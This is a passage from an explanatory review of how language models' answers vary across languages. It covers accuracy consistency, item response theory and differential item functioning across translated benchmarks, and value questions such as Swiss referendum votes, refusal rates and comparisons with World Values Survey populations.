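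Answers mostly agreed well between related languages, and almost perfectly between Croatian and Serbian. On MMLU, however, GPT-4o's agreement was 85% within the Slavic and Romance families but only 55% among Germanic languages, below its average for all pairs. Over all 12 tests, it scored about 65% in German and 78% in Finnish. Such a large gap in ability seems unlikely. The scorer accepted only exact matches, so it may have failed to read many of the German answers.

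### Right in both languages, in one, or in neither

Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, wanted to know whether a new way of prompting made models more consistent or only more accurate. They sorted every pair of answers to the same question into three groups: both correct, one correct, and neither correct. For each group they measured how often the old method gave consistent answers. They then calculated how consistent the new method would be if it changed only the sizes of the groups:

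expected consistency = Σₛ Pr_old(consistent | *s*) × Pr_new(*s*)

Here *s* is the group. Any consistency above this figure can't come from accuracy alone.

The test used short factual questions in 13 languages. When the models answered directly, 49.8% of the answer pairs were consistent. This rose to 74.1% when the models worked through each question in all 13 languages and combined the results. The gain in accuracy alone would have raised it to 68.1%, so accuracy accounted for about 18 of the 24 points gained. In a regression that controlled for the three groups, the odds that two answers were consistent were about 2.4 times as high with the combined method as with direct answers.

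The new method uses the same 13 languages whichever language the user asks in, so asking in Hindi and asking in French involve much the same search, and the answers ought to converge. This makes the extra six points less surprising. Another language model judged both correctness and consistency. The researchers found no errors in its correctness judgments in the 100 examples they checked, but small biases in the judge could still account for part of the six-point gap.

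Multiple choice makes the test simpler, because two correct answers always agree and a correct answer never agrees with a wrong one. Once we know which answers are correct, agreement can vary only on the questions that the model gets wrong in both languages, so we only need to measure how often it picks the same wrong option. This can reveal differences that a single corrected figure hides. Both of the invented models below score 80% in English and 70% in German, and agree on 72 of 100 questions.

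| | Both right | One right | Both wrong, same option | Both wrong, different options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 61 | 28 | 11 | 0 |
| Model Y | 66 | 18 | 6 | 10 |

Both models have a corrected agreement of 0.33. But when Model X fails a question in both languages, it always chooses the same wrong option, as if it had learned false facts that it uses in both. Model Y does so on 6 of 16 such questions, about as often as if it chose at random among the three wrong options. Its agreement is high because it tends to fail the same questions in both languages.

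A model can also fail on the same questions in two languages just because those questions are hard in any language. Suppose half the test is easy, with accuracies of 100% in English and 95% in German, and the other half is hard, with 60% and 45%. The averages are still 80% and 70%. If the errors are unrelated within each half, agreement is 65%, but the formula gives 58% because it treats all questions as equally hard. This makes models look more consistent than they are. To correct for it, an evaluator needs a measure of how hard each question is.

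### Ability and difficulty

Item response theory (IRT) is a set of statistical models that designers of school and psychological tests use to separate the ability of the people taking a test from the difficulty of its questions. In the simplest version, every test-taker *i* has an ability θᵢ and every item *j* has a difficulty *b*ⱼ. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference:

Pr(correct) = σ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*))

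When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher and to 88% if it is two units higher. These units, called logits, make changes at different levels of accuracy comparable. If an item becomes about 0.95 logits harder, accuracy falls from 98% to 95%, or from 60% to 37%, depending on where it started.

The two-parameter version adds a discrimination *a*ⱼ, which determines how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones:

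Pr(correct) = σ(*a*ⱼ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ))

The three-parameter version adds *c*ⱼ, the chance that even a very weak test-taker gets the item right, usually by guessing:

Pr(correct) = *c*ⱼ + (1 − *c*ⱼ) σ(*a*ⱼ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ))

For an item of difficulty 0, the three versions give these chances of a correct answer:

| Item | Ability −2 | Ability 0 | Ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty only | 12% | 50% | 88% |
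| High discrimination (*a* = 2) | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| Low discrimination (*a* = 0.5) | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Guessing (*a* = 1, *c* = 0.25) | 34% | 63% | 91% |

The data are a grid of right and wrong answers, with a row for each test-taker and a column for each item. A program searches for the abilities and item parameters that best fit the grid. Only differences between ability and difficulty matter, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would not change the fit. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, which makes it hard to compare difficulties between two languages.

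### Do questions keep their difficulty in translation?

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) treated language models as the test-takers. They gave the 250 maths problems of MGSM to 102 models in 11 languages, and 400 questions from Global MMLU to 103 models in seven. They fitted the IRT models separately in each language, then compared the items' order of difficulty across languages.

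Their main measure of agreement is Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if the items come in the same order in every language. For random orders, *W* averages 1 divided by the number of languages (0.09 for MGSM and 0.14 for Global MMLU), not 0. The ranges in the table cover six subject areas.

| Parameter (version of IRT) | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (one-parameter) | 0.54 | 0.51–0.66 |
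| Difficulty (two-parameter) | 0.53 | 0.42–0.64 |
| Difficulty (three-parameter) | 0.52 | 0.52–0.66 |
| Guessing (three-parameter) | 0.41 | 0.37–0.55 |
| Discrimination (two-parameter) | 0.19 | 0.13–0.32 |
| Discrimination (three-parameter) | 0.18 | 0.17–0.28 |

The order of difficulty is moderately stable across languages. A question that is hard in English is usually hard in Japanese too, but there are many exceptions. Discrimination is hardly stable, and in some subjects it agrees across languages no better than chance. The difficulty of estimating discrimination doesn't fully explain this. On MGSM, two estimates in the same language, each from a random half of the models, had a correlation of about 0.6. Between different languages, the correlation was about 0.1.

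The instability matters to evaluators who use IRT to shorten a test. Dhar and colleagues chose the most informative half of the Global MMLU items in one language, then ranked models in another language by their accuracy on those items. When they chose items with the one-parameter version of IRT, the ranking correlated at 0.88 with the ranking on the full test. With all three parameters, the correlation fell to 0.73. Choosing items by the models' average accuracy on them, without IRT, also gave 0.88.

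The difficulty order of science and medical items was more consistent across languages than that of the other items, with a *W* of 0.65 against 0.56 in the one-parameter version. Difficulties also correlated more strongly between similar languages. On MGSM the correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian, 0.29 between French and Swahili, and 0.19 between French and Telugu. Some of the low French figures may come from the faulty translations and misread numbers that Peter and colleagues found in MGSM, which would make particular French items look hard.

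The European languages resemble each other, and including them raised the agreement between languages, though a good deal remains without them. Dhar and colleagues concluded that the European languages were not responsible, because *W* rose slightly when they removed all the Indo-European languages, from 0.54 to 0.56 on MGSM and from 0.59 to 0.61 on Global MMLU. But *W* tends to be higher when there are fewer languages, and the removal left only 5 of 11 on MGSM and 3 of 7 on Global MMLU. The average correlation between two languages, which is (*mW* − 1)/(*m* − 1) for *m* languages, fell from 0.50 to 0.45 on MGSM and from 0.52 to 0.41 on Global MMLU.

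### Finding the questions that changed

An item can become harder in Swahili because models are worse at Swahili in general, or because of something specific to that item, such as a mistranslation. The second case is called differential item functioning (DIF). To detect it, an evaluator has to know how much harder the whole test became. Comparing the two sets of item difficulties directly doesn't show this, because each language's difficulty scale has its own arbitrary zero.

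The usual solution is to choose anchor items, which the evaluator assumes are free of differential item functioning (DIF). Suppose an item's difficulty rises by 1.8, from −0.4 in English to 1.4 in Swahili, while the anchors' difficulty rises by 0.6 on average. The 0.6 combines the general effect of Swahili with any difference between the zero points of the two difficulty scales, so the remaining 1.2 is specific to the item. If a model has a 50% chance of answering the item correctly in English, the 0.6 rise alone would reduce its chance to 35% in Swahili, and the item-specific 1.2 reduces it further, to 14%.

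Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages as anchors, and tested the rest for differential item functioning (DIF) relative to English. On MGSM, an average of 48% of the tested items showed significant DIF. On Global MMLU, the average was 32%, but the share was 69% in Swahili and 21% to 27% in Spanish, French, German, Chinese and Japanese. On both tests, the typical difficulty shift among items with significant DIF was large enough to change a model's chance of answering correctly by about 38 percentage points.

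These percentages leave out the anchors. If none of the anchors had DIF, the affected items would make up about 36% of all MGSM items and 24% of all Global MMLU items. Science and mathematics items had the highest rate of DIF on Global MMLU, at 45%, and humanities items had the lowest, at 24%. This is puzzling because science items kept their order of difficulty better. One possible explanation is that science items vary more in difficulty, so an item can become much easier or harder without changing rank much.

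The choice of anchors is the weakest part of the method. Dhar and colleagues picked them because they seemed stable across languages, but the anchors are supposed to establish whether the other items are stable. An item can keep its rank because nearly every model gets it right, which makes its difficulty hard to estimate and a poor guide to the general effect of a language. Errors in the anchors also affect the estimates for all other items. If the true general effect in the example were 1.0 instead of 0.6, the item's own shift would be 0.8, and every other item's estimate would be off by the same 0.4. Most of the tested items seem to have shifted in Swahili, and it's not clear that the remaining quarter are typical of Swahili items. It would be safer to have bilingual reviewers choose the anchors before anyone sees the scores, and then to repeat the analysis with different sets of anchors.

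Another weakness of the significance tests is that they treat the models as independent test-takers. Many open models are modified versions of the same few base models and were trained on similar text, so they tend to fail on the same items. If 100 models carry only as much information as 25 independent ones, the true margins of error are twice as wide as the calculated ones, and some of the flagged items would no longer be significant. The comparison of random halves has the same problem, because related models end up in both halves. Splitting the models by family, so that related models stay in the same half, would be a better test.

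All the models in the study were also much smaller than the leading models, with fewer than 20 billion parameters each. An item that is hard in Swahili only because small models haven't learned a particular word may show no DIF among larger models, but a badly mistranslated item still should. Running the same analysis on larger models would help distinguish these cases, but it would require harder questions, because an item that every model answers correctly in both languages can't show DIF.

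## Do models answer value questions differently in different languages?

Models give different distributions of answers to value questions in different languages. The size of the difference depends on the model, the question and the kind of answer the model has to give. Evaluators can only compare these distributions, because accuracy and item difficulty don't apply to value questions.

### The European Values Study experiment

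Labat and colleagues tested whether models answer alike in every language ("polyglots") or differently ("multitudes"). They took their questions from the European Values Study, which human translators had already translated for real interviews. They selected 172 questions about values and beliefs and matched 142 of them across Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. For the experiment, they used the 24 questions with a five-point answer scale. Fifteen of these ask how much the respondent agrees with a statement, such as "Work is a duty towards society". The other nine ask how concerned the respondent is about the living conditions of some group, from neighbours to all of humanity.

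To account for the effects of format, the team put each question to the models in 5,760 versions. These combined all 120 orders of the five options, the eight languages, two kinds of label (letters and numbers) and three endings after "Answer:" (nothing, a space or a new line). The team took the label with the highest probability as the model's answer. This method has no randomness, so only changes in the prompt could change a model's answer.

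The team first tried ten of the questions on 32 open-weight models. They kept a model only if its most common answer to a question made up, on average, more than 40% of its answers, which is twice what guessing would give. Seven models, all from 2024, passed: four sizes of Qwen2.5, two of Llama 3.1, and Mistral Nemo. These seven then answered the other 14 questions. All of them had had instruction tuning, which trains a model that continues text to act as an assistant. This tuning seems to have mattered more than size. Llama 3.1 70B reached 63% with it and 28% without it, but Gemma 2 27B reached only 25% even with it.

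### Plurality agreement, entropy and mutual information

Labat and colleagues used plurality agreement for screening, which is the share of a model's answers that go to its most common answer. A low value means that the answers vary, but not necessarily because of the language.

To find that out, the researchers used two other quantities. Entropy measures in bits how spread out the answers are. If *pᵢ* is the share of answers that go to option *i*, the entropy of the response *R* is

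H(*R*) = −Σᵢ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

It is 0 if the model always gives the same answer, 1 if it divides its answers equally between two options, and 2.32 if it uses all five options equally. Mutual information is the part of this entropy that disappears, on average, once we know the prompt language *L*:

I(*R*; *L*) = H(*R*) − H(*R* | *L*)

Here H(*R* | *L*) is the average entropy of the answers within a single language. Two hypothetical models show why it is needed. Each agrees with a statement in half of all prompts and disagrees in the other half.

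| | Four of the languages | The other four | Plurality agreement | Entropy | Average entropy within a language | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split by language | Always agrees | Always disagrees | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Split within each language | Half and half | Half and half | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Plurality agreement and entropy are the same for both models. The first model is a perfect multitude because the language completely determines its answer. The second model's answers vary within every language, and knowing the language doesn't help predict them.

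Mutual information is usually small in practice, even when the change in the answers looks large. In the invented question about grown-up children and their elderly parents, the number of answers in agreement rose from 40 out of 100 in English to 65 in German, but the mutual information is only 0.05 bits. Mutual information can also be above zero when the most common answer stays the same. If a model agrees 90% of the time in one language and 60% in another, "agree" is the most common answer in both, but the mutual information is 0.09 bits. An evaluator therefore also has to look at the most common answer in each language.

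The most common answers can mislead too. One survey question is whether employers should prefer the country's own people to immigrants when jobs are scarce. Mistral Nemo's most common answer was to agree in four languages and to disagree in the other four, which looks just like the first model in the table. Yet the mutual information was 0.16 bits, not 1, so the answers within each language must have been very mixed. (This question also changes with the language in another way. The British version asks about British people, and each country's questionnaire names its own.)

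### The questions that divide the languages

The table shows nine of the statements, with the mutual information averaged over the seven models. The last three columns count the most common answer for each of the 56 combinations of model and language, with "agree strongly" merged into "agree" and "disagree strongly" into "disagree".

| Statement (paraphrased) | Mutual information, bits | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
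|---|---|---|---|---|
| You need a job to develop your talents fully | 0.56 | 31 | 16 | 9 |
| Caring for a seriously ill parent is mainly the adult child's duty | 0.43 | 34 | 12 | 10 |
| Work should come first, even if it means less spare time | 0.39 | 12 | 12 | 32 |
| Having children is a duty to society | 0.38 | 8 | 18 | 30 |
| Many claims about environmental threats are exaggerated | 0.20 | 12 | 17 | 27 |
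| Some things in life are more important than protecting the environment | 0.16 | 0 | 2 | 54 |
| Homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples | 0.15 | 55 | 1 | 0 |
| I would give part of my income to prevent pollution | 0.14 | 55 | 1 | 0 |
| Men have more right to a job when jobs are scarce | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 56 |

Language changes the models' answers most on the four statements at the top, which are all about work or family duty. On the four at the bottom, which concern gender, homosexuality and the environment, the answers are almost the same across both languages and models.

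Labat and colleagues suggest that safety training may explain the pattern. Developers train assistants to avoid harm, including discrimination and damage to the environment, and this could have fixed the answers on those subjects but not those on work and family. The explanation fits the statement about men's right to a job, but it fits the environment less well, because the models were divided over whether environmental claims are exaggerated. Mistral Nemo mostly agreed with that statement in six of the eight languages, and Llama 3.1 8B in five. Another possible explanation is that text on the internet already leans heavily one way on the statements at the bottom. Comparing each model with its version from before instruction tuning would be a good test, but the answers of most of those versions depend too much on the order of the options to show any opinion.

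On average, the models' answers to the statement about exaggerated claims were almost as spread out as their answers to the one about having children (an entropy of 1.34 bits against 1.36, with the answers in three groups). But language accounted for about half as much of the spread for exaggerated claims. An evaluator who saw only the entropies might have concluded that the answers to both statements differed equally between languages.

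Differences between models were sometimes larger than differences between languages. Llama 3.1 70B mostly agreed in all eight languages that it is humiliating to receive money without working for it, while Qwen2.5-7B mostly disagreed in seven. Llama 3.1 70B also mostly agreed in seven languages that the country's own people should be preferred for jobs, while Qwen2.5-72B mostly disagreed in seven. The way one developer's model answers a question in German may therefore not be how other models answer it.

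### Does language matter more than the order of the options?

Labat and colleagues conclude that, for the seven models, the language of the question is more informative about the answer than anything else they varied. The kind of label and the character after "Answer:" hardly mattered, each providing at most about 0.03 bits of information about the answer. The gap between language and option order is much smaller.

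| Model | Language, bits | Order, bits | Language, normalised | Order, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.187 | 0.211 | 0.082 | 0.050 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.276 | 0.238 | 0.120 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.199 | 0.227 | 0.083 | 0.052 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.238 | 0.258 | 0.098 | 0.059 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.353 | 0.260 | 0.146 | 0.060 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.214 | 0.209 | 0.088 | 0.048 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.258 | 0.261 | 0.104 | 0.059 |

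In bits, order comes first for four of the seven models. Language comes first for all seven only after normalisation, which for a variable *X* is

normalised mutual information = 2 I(*R*; *X*) / (H(*R*) + H(*X*))

This formula favors language over order. There are eight languages, so H(*L*) is 3 bits, and 120 orders, so their entropy is 6.9 bits. For these models, order would need to carry about 1.8 times as many bits as language to get the same score.

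The researchers had a good reason to correct for the number of orders. Each order has only 48 answers, against 720 for each language, and small groups look different from each other by chance. But the formula doesn't estimate how much of the information is due to chance. A common approximation does. For *k* options, *v* values of the variable and *N* answers in total, chance adds about

(*k* − 1)(*v* − 1) / (2*N* ln 2) bits

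This approximation gives 0.06 bits for order and less than 0.004 for language. The figure for order is probably too high, because the approximation assumes random sampling and the experiment used every combination exactly once. Still, order exceeds language by at most 0.028 bits, so chance could account for the difference in all four models. Someone could check this by shuffling the order labels at random, recalculating the mutual information, and subtracting the result from the published value.

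A fair reading is that language and order matter about equally in these seven models. In 22 of the 25 models that failed the screening, order mattered more even after normalisation. The most extreme was the version of Gemma 2 27B without instruction tuning, for which order alone removed more than half of the uncertainty. (The screening could in principle have thrown out perfect multitudes, since a model with a different steady answer in each language would have had a low plurality agreement. This doesn't seem to have happened, as none of the rejected models had a high mutual information with language.)

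Knowing the language of the question removes only 11% to 20% of the uncertainty about the answer, depending on the model. (These percentages use the five-point scale. The paper's captions mention a three-point scale, but the normalised values fit only the five-point entropies.) The separate effects of the four variables add up to between 25% and 37%. Since the answers had no randomness, the rest must come from combinations of variables, such as an order of options that changes the answer in Russian but not in English.

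### Swiss referendums

The leading models of 2026 are much more capable than these seven, and some are also much more consistent across languages. Before each federal referendum, Swiss voters receive an official booklet in German, French, Italian or Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, used these booklets to ask nine models to vote on 48 referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. In the main version of the experiment, each prompt contained the booklet's short summary and told the model to answer only yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly all the German prompts, which left eight models. The second column shows the share of referendums on which a model gave the same answer in every language, and the others show how often it voted yes.

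| Model | Same answer in every language | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Command A | 77.1% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
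| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

GPT-5.4 changed its answer between languages on one of 48 referendums, Claude Opus 4.6 on three, and Mistral Large on half.

Qwen and Grok each vote the same way in all four languages on 83.3% of referendums. But Grok votes no on about nine referendums in ten, whatever the language, so its four votes would all match 61% of the time even if they were unrelated to each other. Qwen votes yes about half the time, so unrelated votes would all match only 12% of the time. Qwen's consistency is therefore better evidence that it responds to the same proposals in the same way.

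At the other end of the table, much of the inconsistency looks more like a tendency to answer yes or no in a given language than a set of political views. Llama voted yes on 45 of the 48 referendums in Italian. Barmettler classified a yes as the progressive choice in 23 referendums and the conservative choice in 17, so Llama must have supported at least 20 of the progressive proposals and 14 of the conservative ones, a mix that doesn't suggest a coherent political position. Mistral's 82% yes rate in Romansh is less reliable than it looks, because the model gave no usable answer to 42% of the prompts and the rate covers only the 28 or so it did answer. Counting the missing answers as no would lower the rate to about 48%, still far above the 17% in German.

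GPT-5.4 may have achieved its near-perfect score by recognising the referendums and repeating their results. Its German votes matched the actual result in 47 of the 48 referendums. News reports about most of them were probably in its training data, and the title and date of each vote stayed in German in all four versions of the prompt. Barmettler replies that memory can't explain the differences between languages, because a model that remembered the results would answer consistently. That reply works for Mistral and Llama, but GPT-5.4 did answer consistently, so memory could explain its score. He also compared referendums from before and after the models' release dates and found no significant drop in agreement with the results. However, he gives figures only for Command A and Llama, with just eight later referendums each.

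Each model answered each prompt once, with the randomness set to zero, so the scores don't show how often rewording a summary in the same language would have changed a model's vote. For six of the eight models, no two languages differed significantly in the share of yes votes. Their answers may still have changed between languages, because the test detects only a net shift. If a model switched five votes from no to yes and five from yes to no, its share of yes votes would stay the same.

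In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast between models with a different kind of question. They presented dilemmas in which one option upholds one of 12 Chinese social values, such as patriotism or the rule of law, and asked how far the model would favour that option. Qwen3-8B's average score stayed between 89.0 and 93.7 in Chinese, English, Japanese and Russian. Mistral-7B scored 88.1 in English and 91.4 in Russian but only 63.6 in Chinese. Its weaker Chinese may explain the low score, because a model that doesn't understand a dilemma is unlikely to favour either option. Poor translation can't explain it, because the researchers generated the dilemmas in Chinese.

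### Refusals that depend on the language

Sometimes a model gives a clear answer in one language and none in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer on 98% of the Swiss referendums when the prompt contained the short German summary, but on 54% with the Romansh one. With the full booklet, which includes the arguments for and against, the German figure fell to 13%. Grok, in contrast, refused more often in French and German when the text was longer. With either of the two longer versions, it refused 50% to 73% of the French prompts and 22% to 27% of the German ones, compared with fewer than 9% in all other conditions. Barmettler's program counted any ambiguous or multi-paragraph reply as a refusal, so some of these refusals may be answers in the wrong format.

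Models refuse some value questions more often in some languages than in others, but English, where developers do most of their safety training, doesn't always have the most refusals. In *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, Piper (2025) put 15 questions based on the World Values Survey to ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a version of DeepSeek-V3.2, three times each in six languages. When a model refused a borderline question once or twice out of three attempts in English, it generally answered in Hindi, Arabic and Chinese, but it also tended to refuse in French and, less often, in Spanish. Chinese has at least as much training text as French, so the amount of text doesn't seem to explain the difference. An informal test in March 2026, which asked models to rate sensitive topics, had the opposite result for Hindi. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all 20 times in Hindi and gave ratings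 in the other languages.

Refusals can make a model's opinions appear to differ between languages when they don't, depending on how the evaluator counts them. Suppose a model is given 100 value statements in Hindi and agrees with 30 and disagrees with 70. In English it agrees with the same 30, disagrees with 30 of the others and refuses to answer the remaining 40. If the evaluator drops the refusals, agreement is 50% in English and 30% in Hindi, even though the model gave identical answers to the 60 statements it answered in both languages. Comparing only those 60 avoids the mistake but hides the refusals, which matter to someone who wants an answer in English. The consistency scores in the Swiss study leave out refusals in this way. For a referendum question that Mistral refused in Romansh, the score compares only its answers in the other three languages.

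### Ratings and personality tests

The informal test in March 2026 also covered two of the steadiest models in the Swiss study. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and a smaller model from each company rated topics from 0 to 100 for how important and positive they are for society, 20 times per language. The ratings differed noticeably between languages. Ratings for homosexuality, abortion and premarital sex were generally lower in Arabic, while those for Islam, Christianity and religion in general were higher. Ratings for gender equality, democracy and free speech varied less. The typical standard deviation between languages was 6.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 6.9 for Claude Opus 4.6, against 4.2 for each of the smaller models, though the difference between large and small models could easily be due to chance.

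This was a small test, with four languages and a short list of topics, and translation may have changed the meaning of some prompts. But other experiments have found similar shifts in ratings. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses to culturally anchored mental health attitudes*, ChatGPT-4o rated how likely it would be to recommend a therapist to a friend who might be depressed. The average was 81.2 when the key message was in English and 72.3 when it was in Chinese. ChatGPT also rated the depression as slightly more severe in English than in Chinese, but as more severe when the friend was a Chinese speaker living in China than when the friend was an English speaker living in the United States. These two effects went in opposite directions, so the prompt language affected the ratings in some way other than by suggesting the friend's country.

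Personality tests also show shifts. In a 2026 study in the journal *Royal Society Open Science*, researchers gave five chatbots the Big Five Inventory-2, a 60-item questionnaire that measures traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness. According to PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, a Hungarian news article, the chatbots were ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat. Each took the test 30 times in English and 30 times in Chinese, and Le Chat, made by the French company Mistral, also took it in French. The language alone changed the measured traits in several of the models. The 30 repetitions strengthen the study because they show how much the scores vary within one language. But the models are older than those in the Swiss study, and the test items are self-descriptions, such as being outgoing or tidy, so a model could answer them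 differently in Chinese without giving different advice.

Dolan (2026) reports in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* that another study, in *Nature Human Behaviour*, found more relationship-focused answers in Chinese and more individualistic ones in English.

### Steady votes and shifting ratings

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely changed their votes between languages, but their ratings changed by several points. These results are compatible because a yes-or-no answer leaves out most of the information in a rating.

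Suppose a model votes yes on any proposal it would rate above 50, and its English ratings of many proposals are spread evenly from 0 to 100. In Arabic, it rates every proposal 6 points lower. Only the proposals it rates between 50 and 56 in English change from yes to no, which is 6% of all the proposals, or about three out of 48. An evaluator who compared only the votes would find 94% consistency and miss that the model is less favourable to every proposal in Arabic.

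The number of changed votes depends on how many proposals have ratings close to 50, the line between yes and no. ChatGPT's average rating for recommending a therapist was nine points lower in Chinese than in English, but it was still almost three standard deviations above 50. If the question had been "Should your friend see a therapist?", the answer would almost certainly have been yes in both languages. On a topic that the model rates at 53 in English, the same nine-point drop would turn a yes into a no.

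The Swiss study also set the randomness in the models' answers to zero, so it recorded only each model's most probable vote. It would have missed cases where changing the language made that vote less probable but left it the most probable one.

Piper's results are consistent with this. The models gave very similar answers to agree-or-disagree questions in all six languages, but their answers varied more when they could answer freely. Asked which qualities children should learn at home, ChatGPT put good manners first in Chinese, and tolerance and respect first in English. DeepSeek consistently chose tolerance and respect when Piper asked in Chinese, which is evidence against attributing ChatGPT's answer to Chinese culture. Piper made only three attempts per language, so some of the variation in the longer answers is probably random. Piper also noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned in English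 in the chat window before it replied in the user's language. If other models do this too, it would help explain why their broad positions are so similar.

The answer format may not be the only reason for the contrast, because the studies also asked about different subjects. Swiss referendums deal with pensions, energy law and electronic identity cards, and the prompts included a neutral government summary in four languages of the same small country. The March test asked about religion and sex in languages whose speakers live much further apart. A model might change its yes-or-no answers on homosexuality between English and Arabic, or give a Swiss energy law the same 0-to-100 rating in German and French. To separate the effects of format and subject, an evaluator would have to ask the same models the same questions in both formats and sample every answer many times.

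## Do the differences follow the views of people who speak the language?

Germans and Egyptians give different answers to many value questions. A model that answers differently in German and Arabic may have learned those differences from the people who wrote its training text. If so, its German answers should resemble those of Germans, and its Arabic answers those of Egyptians. Researchers check this by comparing models' answers with international opinion surveys. Some have found that asking in a country's language moves a model's answers slightly closer to those of people who live there, but the two are still far from matching.

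### Comparing a model with a population

Studies usually compare models' answers with responses to the World Values Survey. Its latest completed wave, from 2017 to 2022, asked people in 66 countries largely the same questions. The method of comparison comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which used opinion polls to compare models with 60 demographic groups in the United States.

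For each question, the evaluator has one answer distribution from the people and one from the model, and needs a number for the distance between them. One option is the Jensen–Shannon distance. If *p* and *q* are the two distributions and *m* is their average, then

distance = √(½ Σᵢ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ*/*mᵢ*) + ½ Σᵢ *qᵢ* log₂(*qᵢ*/*mᵢ*))

This distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. It ignores the order of the options, so "agree" and "disagree strongly" count as equally far from "agree strongly". The Wasserstein distance accounts for order by measuring the average number of steps that answers have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Dividing it by the largest possible number of steps, three for four options, gives a figure between 0 and 1. Researchers usually subtract either distance from 1, so that a higher score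 means a closer match.

In this invented example, most people agree strongly with a statement.

| | Agree strongly / agree / disagree / disagree strongly | Jensen–Shannon score | Wasserstein score | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70 / 10 / 10 / 10 | | | 80% |
| Model A | 10 / 70 / 10 / 10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 80% |
| Model B | 10 / 10 / 10 / 70 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 20% |
| Model C | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 50% |

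Model A's answers are milder than people's views and Model B's contradict them, but both models get the same Jensen–Shannon score. Model C's answers express no opinion and still score 0.61 and 0.70, so a score that looks high may be only weak evidence that a model's answers match people's views.

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, use only the last column. They calculate the share in favour of each topic, for the model and for a country, and compare how the two rank the topics. Here too a high score needs a comparison, because most of the countries they studied correlate with each other at 0.7 to 0.95. A model that matched Americans perfectly would therefore also appear to match Danes quite well.

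### GlobalOpinionQA

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison across countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, of which 2,203 come from the Pew Research Center's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They put the questions to one of Anthropic's models and scored its answers with the Jensen–Shannon distance.

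When the questions were in English and didn't mention a country, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) reports a similar result for five other models, whose answers to English prompts were closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

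Durmus and colleagues translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, but the model's answers did not become more like those of people who speak these languages. When asked in Russian, the model still answered more like Americans and Canadians than like Russians.

Naming the country worked better. When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would respond, the model's answers overall became most similar to those of Russians. On some questions, though, the shift was too large. About 31% of Russians say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, the same share as in the United States. The model gave that answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when the prompt named Russia, apparently because it associated Russia with conservative views.

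### Prompt language against a named country

The language of a prompt hints at the user's country, and a prompt can also state the country explicitly. An evaluator needs prompts in English and in the local language, each with and without the country's name, to separate these two effects.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026) tested ten models released by early 2025 on 63 survey questions in 11 languages, each paired with one country. Some prompts named no perspective, while others told the model to reply as, for example, a Turkish person. Both the language and the named country changed the answers, but naming the country brought them closer to the survey results than changing the language did. Naming the country in its paired language brought them no closer than naming it in English.

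The answers stayed closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, whatever the prompt. Japan's place in this group would be surprising if the cause were Western training text. The models gave fairly neutral answers to most questions, so their answers may simply have been closest to those of countries whose averages are near the middle of the scale.

The way a prompt mentions the country also affects the answers. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares saying that the user is from a country, telling the model to answer as a person from there, and asking it to predict what such a person would say. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Asking for a prediction moved the answers towards the survey results most reliably in three of the four. The gains were mostly on questions about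 religion, gender roles and attitudes to work and money. Questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult.

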